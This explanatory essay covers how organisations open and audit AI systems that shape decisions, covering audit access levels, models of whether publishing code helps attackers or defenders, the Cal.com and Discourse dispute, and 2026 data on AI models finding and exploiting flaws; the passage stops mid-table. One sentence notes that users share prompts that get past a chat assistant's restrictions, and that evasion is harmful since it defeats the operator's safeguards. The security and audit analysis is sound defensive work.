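# Opening and Independently Auditing AI Systems That Mediate Human Decisions

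## What these systems are, and what opening or auditing one means

A decision-mediating system is an AI system whose output shapes what a person or group decides, by filtering, scoring, advising or summarising. People still make the decision, at least formally, but the system has already chosen the posts they read, scored the file they are reviewing or drafted the statement they vote on, and they can rarely see how it did so.

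An organisation that wants others to trust such a system can open it by publishing some or all of its workings for outside experts to study. It can also submit to an independent audit, in which a party that neither built the system nor depends on the result checks it against stated criteria. Neither replaces the other. Published code may go unread, and an auditor can confidentially examine material that nobody could lawfully publish.

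### Four kinds of system

A filter, such as Facebook's News Feed, selects and orders what people see. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) recounts that around 2017 one of the formulas behind the feed gave an emoji "reaction" five times the weight of a "like". The change amplified emotional content, and Facebook's own data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021.

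A scorer assigns a number to a person or case, and an official acts on the number. The city of Rotterdam used one to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. An adviser answers one user's questions, as OpenAI's ChatGPT does when someone asks whether to see a doctor about a symptom.

Some systems mediate between people. In the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024, group members write their opinions on a question. A language model drafts several group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner from those predictions. The members then criticise the winning draft, and the first model revises it. Polis, an older tool for large online consultations, uses simpler statistics. Participants vote on one another's short statements, and the software groups people who vote alike and shows the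 statements that win agreement across groups.

These kinds of system differ in whom their errors harm. When a chat assistant gives bad advice, the person harmed is usually the user. A caseworker uses a fraud score, but its errors harm a claimant who may not know the score exists. A mediator can drop a minority's view from the group statement and still leave most of the group satisfied. So a survey showing that users are satisfied is poor evidence that a scorer or mediator works well.

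### The parts of a system

People speak of "the algorithm", but there are at least seven things that an organisation could publish or an auditor could ask for:

- source code, the human-readable instructions of the program;
- model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a trained model responds (whoever holds them can run and alter the model);
- training data, the examples from which training derived the weights;
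- prompts and settings, such as the standing instructions that an operator gives a chat assistant before the user types anything, or Facebook's factor of five;
- thresholds, the cut-offs that turn a score into an action;
- logs, the records of what went in, what came out and what someone did next;
- the human procedure, meaning who sees the output, how long they have to consider it and whether they may overrule it.

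*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) lists other things an organisation can disclose about these parts, including the system's objective, the size and demographics of the dataset, and the results of validation tests.

The last four parts in the list get too little attention. A welfare office that lowers its threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 may investigate many more people without changing any of the model's weights. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that failures also come from data pipelines and from the connections between subsystems, where testing the model alone would not find them.

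### What reading the code reveals

Suppose a welfare office uses a fixed rule that flags a claim if the declared income is more than €500 below the figure in the tax records. Anyone who reads the rule can work out by hand which claims it will flag. The data may be wrong, but the code shows nearly all of how the system behaves.

Now suppose the office uses a trained model instead. Here is an invented one with two yes-or-no inputs, each counting as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

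z = −2 + a × (moved house this year) + b × (single parent)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The code contains these two formulas and an instruction to investigate anyone who scores above 0.5. The weights a and b are in a separate file, which training produced. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.2, a single parent who has just moved scores 0.43 and is not investigated. If b is changed to 1.0 and the code stays the same, that person scores 0.62 and is investigated.

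If a model had only two weights, publishing them would be enough to show how it behaves. A large language model has billions of weights, and researchers can work out only fragments of its behaviour by reading them. To learn the rest, someone has to run the model and observe its outputs.

Cen and Alur use the term "model skeleton" for a model's architecture and the connections between its components, without the weights. Models with identical skeletons can behave very differently, and so can models that share training data. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity or underspecification. Of the kinds of access Cen and Alur compare, only access to the trained model avoids this problem. Lawyers have reached a similar view. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls source code disclosure a partial solution and cites the scholar Christian Sandvig, who observed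 that some algorithms may misbehave only in combination with a particular dataset.

The code is still useful because it shows which inputs the system takes, the order in which its components run, and which exceptions a programmer wrote in by hand. If a fraud score uses nationality as an input, that is already a finding. Someone reading Facebook's formula would have seen the factor of five and could have asked what it was for, but could not have learned from the formula alone how it affected angry posts.

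Some of those who argue against reading source code have an interest in keeping it closed. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, asserted that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code. The paper calls this assertion unsubstantiated. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) rates the value of source code as low for most explanations, but still expects the authorities to demand it when an accident needs explaining.

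### Degrees of openness

| What is public | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Try the system from outside, if it has a public interface |
| Documentation | Compare the organisation's claims with what users experience |
| Code | Trace the inputs, the steps and the hand-written rules |
| Code and weights | Run the system on cases of their own choosing, and alter it |
| Everything needed to rebuild it | Retrain the system and study how the data shaped its behaviour |

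A release can include some parts of a system and omit others. The social network X published code for its feed but not the learned weights. Developers of open-weight language models release the weights but withhold the training code and data, as the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) explains.

The most open levels matter most to someone looking for bias. CNIL's *Open source practices in artificial intelligence*, an analysis by the French data protection authority, distinguishes three cases. If only the model is open, outsiders can check it for bias in specific uses. If the training data is open too, they can also check whether that data represents the population. To find bias in how people collected and labelled the data, they also need documentation of that process. Similarly, according to *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget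 the Lessons of Open Source*, by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, people who have a model's weights and training code but no information about its training data have only a limited ability to find or fix vulnerabilities (flaws that let someone break a system's security).

Full release allows experiments that no other form of access does. The research institute Ai2 publishes its language model Olmo with its training data and intermediate versions. Researchers added new information to that data and watched the model memorise or forget it.

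### The open-source AI definition and the quarrel over data

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, approved a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under this definition, anyone may use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it without asking permission. The developer must release the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

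The main dispute is over the fact that developers do not always have to release the training data itself. The Open Source Initiative's FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, sorts training data by what the law allows. Developers must share data that is free to share, and must say where to find data that others can inspect or buy. They need only give a detailed description of data they cannot share, such as patient records.

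Critics answer that without the data nobody can confirm what a model learned from, or reproduce it. Two of the definition's first opponents, Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition for software, and Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, had not changed their minds when FOSS Force (2025) asked them a year later. The Open Source Initiative replies that requiring all the data would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude it from medicine. It also denies that training data is equivalent to source code. In November 2026, the Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced a series of meetings on the definition's future.

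The critics are right about one point that matters to auditors. A substantially equivalent system is not the same system, and because of model multiplicity, a rebuilt model could match the original's overall accuracy but make its errors on different people. But no city could publish its welfare recipients' files, so a fraud score could never pass the stricter test. In that case, it helps to give an auditor confidential access to the files.

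Sources also disagree about whether openness comes in degrees. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) treats open source as a threshold that a system either meets or misses. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* describes a gradient, with each layer of the system assessed separately. Technology ministers of the G7 countries also rejected the open-or-closed classification in June 2026, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. A threshold suits legislators, who have to decide which systems qualify for an exemption, but someone examining a particular system needs to know how open each layer is.

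### Kerckhoffs's principle

People who favour publication often appeal to a rule from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy learns its design. Only the key has to stay secret, and users must be able to change it at will.

The principle is often taken to require publication, but a designer can follow it just by assuming that the design will leak. Publishing a weak design also does not make it strong. The principle allows secrets that are small and replaceable, such as passwords and signing keys. Model weights don't qualify because they are expensive to replace, and once someone has copied them, nobody can recall the copy.

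Kerckhoffs's reasoning also doesn't address gaming, which means changing one's inputs to get a better output without changing what the system is supposed to measure. For example, a claimant who learns that a recent move raises the fraud score can delay reporting the move. Ciphers don't have this problem. The reasoning implies that a score that works only while its rules are secret will stop working when they leak, but it doesn't show that a more robust score exists.

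### Audits, evaluations and bug bounties

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. For an audit, a qualified party must systematically examine an organisation's records, technologies and claims, so that others can rely on those claims or know that the organisation meets a standard. Running a chat assistant through a thousand medical questions is an evaluation, and it can serve as evidence in an audit once there is a criterion to judge the answers against.

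Whether an audit finds a system fair can depend on the definition of fairness it uses. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. It compared false positive rates, the share of people who did not reoffend but had been marked as likely to, and argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants. The developer answered that the tool met a different standard, calibration, under which a given score corresponds to the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. Vadlamani and colleagues describe later work that supported both claims, each under its own definition of fairness.

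A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, usually security flaws. Participants choose what to examine, and no one commits to checking the whole system. A year without reports may mean that the system is sound or that no one tried very hard.

For someone commissioning an audit, the most important distinction is between security audits and behaviour audits. A security audit looks for vulnerabilities in code, configuration and infrastructure, such as a database that any stranger can download. A behaviour audit tests how the system affects people, for example by measuring its error rates for different groups. A system can pass either audit and fail the other, so knowing that it passed an audit means little without knowing which kind. For example, a fraud-scoring system can run on well-defended servers and still send investigators to innocent single parents twice as often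 as to innocent couples.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) draws finer distinctions, classifying audits as ethical, legal or technical by the standard they apply, and notes that a single audit can combine all three. Cen and Alur instead classify auditors. Internal auditors belong to the organisation, external auditors work for it under contract, and third-party auditors, such as regulators or journalists, have no obligations to it. Whether an external auditor counts as independent depends on what the contract makes them rely on.

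Audits also differ in how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the code, the weights and the model's internal states, and grey-box access falls between the two. Cen and Alur compare a black-box auditor to someone who can crash-test a car, and an auditor with the weights to someone who can also inspect every component.

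Papers define white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues put source code and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, while Cen and Alur usually leave it out. An audit report that claims white-box access should therefore list what the auditor received.

### The order of the work

Someone responsible for one of these systems must first decide whether publication would help attackers more than defenders, and then which of the seven parts to publish. Publication is little use unless outsiders can confirm that the published system is the one in use, so the next step is to provide that proof. Before an audit's testing starts, the organisation and the auditor agree what the auditor may see and test. The choice of auditor and who pays must also be settled by then, although the reasons are easier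 to follow once one knows what the work involves. A report, repairs and a second check follow the testing. The law already dictates some of these choices, and the record of compulsory audits gives some idea of how well the legal rules work.

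## Whether publishing code helps attackers or defenders more

Supporters of publishing source code expect outside experts to find flaws and report them, while opponents expect attackers to find the same flaws and use them to break into the system that runs the code. Both happen, so anyone deciding whether to publish needs to know which effect is larger in their case.

Ross Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* shows that, under ideal conditions, publishing code helps attackers and defenders equally. Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, first presented the result in 2002, and it dismayed people who took it to mean that open systems are never better. He intended it as a baseline. Whether a real system is safer open or closed depends on how it departs from the ideal conditions.

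### Anderson's equivalence result

The proof uses a model from reliability engineering. Each flaw has its own rate ε, the chance that an hour of random testing triggers it. Obvious flaws have high rates and turn up within minutes, while obscure ones can take years. If testers remove every flaw as soon as they hit it, a flaw with rate ε is still present after t hours with probability e^(−εt). While it remains, it adds ε to the system's failure rate. The expected failure rate after t hours is therefore the sum of ε × e^(−εt) over all flaws.

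To work out that sum, one needs to know how many flaws there are at each rate. Anderson and two colleagues had earlier argued that in a large program with a long history of testing, the density of flaws at rate ε is about K/ε. Obscure flaws far outnumber obvious ones, and K is a constant that depends on the quality of the original code (lower is better). The sum then becomes an easy integral over all rates from zero upwards:

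failure rate = ∫ ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = K × ∫ e^(−εt) dε = K/t

Doubling the testing only halves the failure rate. Engineers had already found in practice that a large program will run for 100,000 hours between failures only if someone tests it for at least that long.

Suppose that flaws are λ times harder to find without the source code. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems. If the testers don't have the source code, t hours of their work are worth only t/λ hours, and more flaws remain in the program. An attacker with the source code would find them at a rate of K/(t/λ), or λK/t. But the attacker doesn't have it either and works λ times more slowly, so the λ cancels and the rate returns to K/t.

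Here is the calculation for 10,000 hours of testing and λ = 4:

| Who has the source code | Testing, in hours with source | Rate at which an attacker finds flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | K/10,000 |
| Nobody, not even the testers | 2,500 | K/(4 × 2,500) = K/10,000 |
| Insiders only | 10,000 | K/(4 × 10,000) = K/40,000 |
| Everyone, and outsiders raise the total to 50,000 hours | 50,000 | K/50,000 |

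Most companies with closed software are in the third row, because their own staff can read the code. If such a company publishes its code, attackers immediately become four times faster, and the rate rises from K/40,000 to K/10,000. Outsiders must then contribute 30,000 hours of testing to bring the rate back down to K/40,000. In general, with T hours of inside testing, publication helps the company only if it attracts more than (λ − 1) × T extra hours.

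Only the extra testing hours that publication brings count, because outsiders test closed software too. Anderson notes that a commercial product may have tens of thousands of beta testers, whose work soon far exceeds what a few dozen employees did with the source code. If outsiders put in a million hours whether or not the code is published, the rates in this example are K/1,040,000 for closed software and K/1,010,000 for open. Closed software still does better, but by so little that other considerations should decide whether to publish.

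### Where the symmetry breaks

The result assumes that there are enough flaws for statistical methods to apply, that the flaws are independent, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one immediately. Anderson lists many ways these assumptions fail.

The least realistic assumption is that vendors fix reported flaws promptly. IBM used to repair a flaw in its mainframe operating system the eighth time someone reported it. Customers also delay installing patches, often sensibly, since an update can break something they depend on. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, the 2002 version of the argument, describes a vendor that was given nine months to fix a flaw and spent all nine arguing internally about which department was to blame. When repairs are this slow, extra testing by well-meaning outsiders adds to a backlog of reports, while attackers can use the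 flaws they find right away. Some vendors may even keep their source code closed to avoid the cost of fixing the many additional bugs that testers would find with it.

Timing also matters, since K/t describes a system that has settled down. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can search the code of the open operating system Linux to see whether it applies. Checking Windows, whose code is closed, means building tests, which takes longer.

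Finding one flaw also often leads researchers to related ones. For about 20 years banks protected cash machine PINs with specialised processors that hardly anyone outside the industry had examined. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Because secrecy had postponed testing, many more followed quickly, and the technology became largely ineffective.

Other departures favour openness. Programmers may write more carefully when they know strangers will read their work, which would lower K. *Increased security through open source* (2008) makes this argument, and adds that open code lets people who rely on a system assess its risks for themselves and makes patching easier. Anderson also offers rough evidence from Windows and Linux. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so it should have had far more testing and far fewer remaining flaws, yet people were reporting about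 fifty vulnerabilities a year in each. He infers that Linux made up the difference through better code or more effective testers.

However, publishing code does not ensure that people will read it. Volunteers fix what irritates them, and Anderson doubts that they will ever study a dull component such as a smartcard driver as hard as a hostile government might. The Heartbleed flaw later confirmed his concern when it remained in the public code of the encryption library OpenSSL for two years.

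The point he considers most relevant is that attackers have the advantage whether the code is open or closed. If a program has a million flaws that each show up once in a billion hours, together they cause a failure every 1,000 hours, so an attacker needs about that long to find one. A defender who tests for a million hours will remove about a thousand flaws, but the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is only one in a thousand.

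### Swire's model

Anderson's model needs numbers that few organisations have. The law professor Peter Swire offers a model that is easier to apply in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). Computer security experts say that obscurity gives no security, while soldiers say that disclosure helps the enemy. Swire reconciles these views by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

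| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: makes little difference |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: tell trusted defenders | Military: keep secret |

How much attackers learn from published code depends largely on how easily they can probe the system without it. A hidden minefield works well against the first soldiers who cross it, but a hacker can attack a copy of a mass-market program ten thousand times at home and learn from each failure, so secrecy soon gives the program little protection. How much defenders gain depends on how many of them need the information and whether anyone can reach them privately. An army can send a warning down the chain of command, but the maker of a program that thousands of strangers have installed often can't tell them about a flaw without telling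 everyone.

Social media feeds are easy to probe. A spammer can open a hundred accounts, post variations of one message and see which travels furthest. Publishing the ranking code saves the spammer some of this work, but a persistent spammer would have learned much of what the code reveals anyway. Only the company that runs the feed can fix it, so publication helps defenders only to the extent that outsiders notice and report problems. Since publication helps each side only modestly, a feed belongs somewhere near the public domain cell.

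Secrecy lasts longer for a fraud score, because a welfare claimant never sees the score, applies perhaps once a year and risks prosecution for experimenting. Publication would teach a would-be cheat a great deal, and a single office fixes all the flaws, so Swire's test puts the score close to the military case. If forty cities buy the same score from one supplier, it moves towards the information-sharing case, because all forty need to hear about a flaw. Secrecy also protects less against an organised gang that files hundreds of false claims, because the gang can probe the score far more easily than one claimant can.

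Anyone with an account on a chat assistant can send it thousands of prompts, and users share the ones that get past its restrictions, so hiding the code around the model gives little protection. Hiding the weights protects more, because anyone with a copy can experiment unobserved. A company that runs one assistant on its own servers can fix a flaw for everyone at once, but if hundreds of firms have installed the same software themselves, publishing its flaws may be the only way to reach them all.

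For systems like these, the model has a serious gap because it counts only the harm that attackers do. A fraud score that wrongly flags single parents harms them with no attacker involved, and the claimants who would benefit from disclosure appear in none of the four cells. The model also fits gaming badly. Anderson assumes that defenders can remove a flaw once they find it, but claimants can game an input such as a recent house move for as long as the office uses it. So the military cell gives a reason to withhold the details that help cheats, but not to withhold error rates.

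The computer scientist Edward Felten replied to Swire in Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* that the analysis was worthwhile but slightly missed the point of the slogan, which restates Kerckhoffs's principle that security should rely on secret keys, not secret designs. A random key is easy to change, and one can measure its strength by calculating how long it would take to guess, which nobody can do for a design. The military relies on secret designs when it has no choice. For example, a troopship has to cross the ocean by some route, and encryption can't hide the ship.

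Felten's point suggests a solution for some scoring systems. If a welfare office picks a share of its investigations by lottery, the draw works like a key. The office can publish its full method, and a cheat still won't know whether a particular claim will be picked.

### What the older records show

Two studies from around 2010 compared the security records of open and closed software. Guido Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, examined eight open and nine closed packages, pairing similar ones where he could, such as Firefox and Internet Explorer. He took the published vulnerabilities from the US National Vulnerability Database as it stood in January 2009 and searched for the patches by hand.

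| Median across packages | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of flaws, from 0 to 10 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Share of flaws that were highly severe | 30.3% | 46.0% |
| Share of flaws still unpatched | 17.6% | 30.4% |

Open software did better on all three measures, but Schryen concluded that open and closed software did not differ significantly. If there were no real difference in severity, chance would produce a gap as large as the first about 11% of the time and one as large as the second about 6% of the time. But a test on only 17 packages can easily miss a real difference, so the result is weak evidence that the two are equal.

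Schryen's finding about vendors is more convincing. Microsoft had left 4% of the known flaws in Office 2003 unpatched, against 66% in Internet Explorer 7. Both products were closed source and came from the same company, so closure can't explain the gap. Schryen concluded that a vendor's policy matters more than its development model, although open development seemed to prevent the worst patching records. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), which covered up to a decade of data on open and closed programs, similarly found that factors outside the software had much more influence than the software's own properties on how soon people found its first flaws.

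Anderson's K/t model predicts that discoveries slow down as total testing increases. But in 12 of the 17 packages in Schryen's data, published flaws accumulated at a steady pace, so either people were testing harder every year or they had found only a small fraction of the flaws.

Schryen could count only published flaws, and he could not adjust for each program's size or popularity. His data also left out what attackers did with the flaws. Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied this with logs from intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for signs of known attacks. According to LinuxInsider's *FOSS*, he used 400 million alerts recorded over two years for 960 clients of one security company, and classified the software behind each vulnerability as open or closed. Attempts to exploit flaws in open-source software began about three days sooner than for closed-source software,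 and their overall penetration, or how widely they spread, was roughly 50% higher.

Ransbotham (2016), in *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?*, suggests that open code benefits from its many readers before release, but that after someone announces a flaw, attackers can read the same code to learn exactly how the flaw works.

The security researcher Dave Aitel (2010), in *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, objected that a single heavily exploited bug in WordPress, the open-source website software, could skew the study's results. He also pointed out that Microsoft bundles its patches, so an attacker needs to build only one exploit per bundle, whereas open projects release fixes one at a time, which gives attackers a reason to build several. The logs also missed attacks on undisclosed flaws.

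Even if Aitel is wrong on every point, the study measures risk per disclosed flaw, and total risk also depends on the number of flaws. Suppose early readers remove half the flaws in an open program, and each remaining flaw draws 50% more attacks. The program would face 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times as many attacks as a closed one. Xakep (2010) reported that Ransbotham himself declined to call open source less secure, partly because people tend to catch more of its flaws before release.

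His explanation is still sound, but the three-day figure is out of date because it reflects how long a person took to turn an announcement into a working attack. In 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview did this in hours, for about $2,000 per exploit, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. The model used recently disclosed flaws in both Firefox, which is open, and the core of Windows, which is closed. A patch now reveals much of what an attacker needs. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) explains that comparing the old and new versions of a program narrows the search to a handful of lines, while organisations take an average of 55 days to install a traditional patch. An attacker who needs hours instead of days has nearly the same head start against open and closed software. Schryen's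 observation about vendors holds up better, since fast scanning doesn't help a company that leaves known flaws unfixed.

### Cal.com and Discourse

In April 2026 Cal.com, which makes software for scheduling meetings, closed its source code after five years as an open-source company. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Bailey Pumfleet gave security as the only reason. He argued that finding a way into an application once took a skilled hacker a lot of time, but now anyone could point an AI model at a public codebase and scan it systematically, so publishing the code was "like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". He cited a 27-year-old flaw in the BSD operating system that AI had found and turned into working exploits within hours. Cal.com left a version for hobbyists, Cal.diy, under an open licence, but by then the company had rewritten core parts of its commercial product,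 including login and data handling.

Discourse, which makes forum software used by more than 22,000 communities, replied with a post titled *Discourse is Not Going Closed Source*. It agreed that the threat was real but rejected closing the source as the remedy. A web application sends much of its code to every visitor's browser, including the code that checks what users type and the format of requests to the server. Attackers can study all of that, and AI makes it easier. Closing the repository mostly reduces the number of defenders who can see the whole system.

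Pumfleet's argument is stronger than many of its critics allow. Cal.com can scan its own source code while keeping it from attackers, which is the third row of Anderson's table and the best position for any company that expects little outside help. But cheap scanning alone is not a reason to close the source. If AI multiplies attackers' hours by ten, the risk to both the open and the closed version rises tenfold, and the ratio between the two risks stays at λ until the amount of testing changes.

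Discourse's point about probing amounts to a claim that λ is low for web applications. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, records a flaw in Cal.com's own software that let an attacker take over any user's account by supplying that user's email address in an update to the login session. An attacker could have found this flaw without the source by trying the attack on the running site. With the source, an attacker or an AI scanner could have detected directly that the program accepted the address without checking it. So λ was above one for this flaw, though perhaps not by much. The flaw was fixed in January 2026, while the code was still open, and the database recorded no exploitation at that time.

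Discourse also argued that AI can find flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable versions that vendors ship to customers. One reader of FOSS Force (2026) commented that all software would soon be open source for practical purposes, because AI can reconstruct source code from compiled programs. *VulDec* (2026) describes a system that converts a compiled program into assembly code, a low-level listing of its instructions, uses a language model to turn that into something like the original source, and then searches the result for flaws. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) surveys AI agents that do similar work, mostly by running decompilers (programs that recover readable code) that human analysts already used.

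But *VulDec* also states that finding flaws from source code is far more mature, so λ for compiled programs is falling but has not reached one. The argument doesn't apply to Cal.com's hosted service at all, because the server code never leaves the company's machines, so attackers have no copy to take apart as they would with an installed program. The same is true of a fraud score that runs on a city's own servers. An attacker can take apart a chat app on a phone, but usually not the model behind it.

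Another claim is that open projects share the cost of defence. Hundreds of outside developers have contributed security patches to Discourse, and the company says its bug bounty works better because researchers can read the code. Its most impressive figure, the 50 security issues fixed in a recent monthly release, supports the claim less than it appears to, because Discourse's own team found those issues by running AI scans for several days. The scanner examines hundreds of components one by one, and an agent must then prove each suspected flaw by writing a test that fails on a working copy of the software. A closed-source company could do the same with its own code. Discourse puts the cost of a full scan at $2,000 at retail prices, or about $50 on a subscription, so few software companies need outsiders to share the cost.

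Cheap scanning therefore makes it harder for publication to help defenders on balance. The break-even point is (λ − 1) × T extra hours of outside testing, and AI raises T, the amount of testing insiders can do. If Cal.com's scans are worth 100,000 hours and λ is still 4, outsiders would have to add 300,000 hours. If AI also becomes so good at probing running systems that λ drops to 1.2, they would need to add only 20,000. Neither company reports a measurement of λ. A simple, direct test would be to run the same scanner on the same flawed service with and without its source code and compare what it finds.

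The best security argument for staying open, which Discourse only touches on, comes from an observation that Pumfleet took as a reason to close. He complained that each AI scanner finds different flaws, so no company can know what is actually secure. Anderson described the same pattern among human testers. A program can seem reliable after one person has tested it for a long time, then fail quickly when someone else tests it. If scanners differ in this way, an hour from an outsider with a different tool is more useful than another hour with the company's own.

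Discourse suspects that Cal.com had other motives. Competitors can copy open code, communities argue about decisions, and investors ask why the company gives its product away. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats security and competition as largely independent reasons for secrecy, so Discourse could be right about Cal.com's motives even if Cal.com is right about security. Discourse also has a commercial interest in openness and in customers believing that openness is safe.

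The two companies may have chosen differently because their circumstances differ. Discourse can patch every forum it hosts within hours, but it also has to reach the communities that run the software themselves, and public code and fixes are valuable to them. A company that serves everyone from its own machines has less to gain from publishing its code, and most feeds and fraud scores are run this way.

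### Measurements from 2026

Counts of known flaws can't settle whether publishing code helps attackers or defenders more. FOSS Force's *Fresh Eyes on Old Code* (2026) reports that submissions to the international catalogue of vulnerabilities rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and explains that better detection would produce such a rise even if software were no less secure than before. AI helped find one flaw in OpenSSL that may have been there for two decades. Vendors of closed software are also finding more flaws, and Microsoft's patches for September 2026 covered about 964.

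A large scan suggests that public code still contains many unreported vulnerabilities. NOVA, an AI system built by the security company Palo Alto Networks, scanned 3,915 open-source projects over two months and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security, only 85 of them matched anything on the public record. About 92% of the reported vulnerabilities were of kinds that older automated tools rarely catch because nothing crashes, such as a program that checks who a user is but not what that user may do. The company has not named the projects, so outsiders cannot check the count.

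If the figure is even roughly right, it is awkward for both camps. Many eyes had not found these flaws, even though anyone could have read the code. Then again, it was an outside defender who found them, and only because the code was public. The tiny overlap also recalls Anderson's program with a million flaws. Defenders can remove thousands without hitting the one that an attacker will use. (The overlap may be larger than it seems, since other people could have found some of the same flaws and kept quiet.)

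One defence against so many flaws is to cut off access to code that users don't need. Anthropic tried this on 25 open-source projects, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. In OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access, a stranger could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before the program checked whether the feature was switched on. The maintainers changed this, and about 20% of the code is now out of reach for anyone who hasn't logged in. The change protects against every flaw in those lines, including those nobody has found, so it is a better use of outside reviewers than hunting bugs one at a time.

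*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Thomas Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence on what AI does for defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American companies early access to Mythos Preview, which found and exploited flaws far better than any public model. Mosk compared 13 of these firms with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms excluded, over the six months before and after the launch. Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws, each adding about 36 a month to an earlier average of 29. The number of published flaws found by their own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32.

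The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. Much of this drop occurred because the number of disclosures doubled while the number of exploited flaws did not change. Mosk does establish that publishing the extra flaws did not lead to more exploitation. The size of the increase in disclosures is less certain. Measured against 26 large firms outside China over a shorter period, it was about 40%.

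In Anderson's terms, these companies were insiders with source code and, for some months, a better tool than the attackers had. Their advantage came from the tool and early access to it. Both open and closed software benefited, but Mosk did not compare the two. He found that researchers who had worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. Newcomers more than replaced them, so the firms' total of outside reports still rose. An organisation that relies on volunteers should expect them to move to software where flaws are easier to find.

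Finding flaws helps defenders only if someone repairs them, and AI helps attackers and defenders less equally at that stage. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Tobias Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems paired tasks, one to exploit a flaw and one to repair it, in five software environments whose flaws had no public solutions. The systems scored higher on repair in two environments and on attack in three. Where the gap was widest, the average scores were 0.60 for attack and 0.08 for repair. On 209 flaws that were already public, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was much better at attack than the older GPT-5.3-Codex, with 201 successes to 161, but only slightly better at repair, with 178 to 175.

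In a separate experiment, Heldt and colleagues let attackers and defenders respond to each other repeatedly, to see whether repairs held. In 92 of 524 checks (about 18%), another exploit worked after a defender stopped the original one. Some checks took place before defenders had finished their work, and the researchers chose software they knew well, so the percentage may not hold elsewhere. But Anderson's model assumes that finding a flaw removes it. If one repair in six fails, an hour of defensive testing would be worth less than an hour of attack.

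Human maintainers are a bottleneck too. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that the developers of curl, a data transfer tool that many other programs rely on, ended their bug bounty because of a flood of poor and invented reports, some written by AI. Google stopped accepting submissions to its own open-source reward programme in October 2026 for similar reasons. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software* describes how curl's maintainers took no security reports in July because they needed a rest. Many of the flaws that AI finds in open projects still await a patch. If an organisation publishes its code without paying someone to read the reports, attackers benefit while defenders gain little.

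The risk is greatest just after publication. Suppose a city has tested its software for 10,000 hours and then releases the code, with λ at 4. The rate at which an attacker finds flaws immediately rises from K/40,000 to K/10,000. If outsiders contribute 1,000 hours of useful testing a week, which is optimistic for municipal software, the rate takes 30 weeks to fall back to K/40,000. The city could instead run AI scans equivalent to 30,000 hours of testing and fix the flaws they find before it publishes the code. At the prices Discourse quotes, the scans would cost very little, and most of the expense would be staff time for the repairs.

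## Deciding which parts of the system to publish

A city that has scanned and repaired its fraud-scoring software can publish the code and keep everything else private, or do the reverse. Outsiders learn something different from each part of a system, and each part helps attackers in a different way. The parts also differ in how far an organisation can limit the damage if publication proves to be a mistake. A city can limit the damage from publishing a threshold by changing it overnight, which soon makes the old one useless. Releasing someone's welfare file is harder to remedy because the city can't change that person's life history.

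| Part | What outsiders can check | What an attacker gains | Can the organisation undo it? | Usual middle course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
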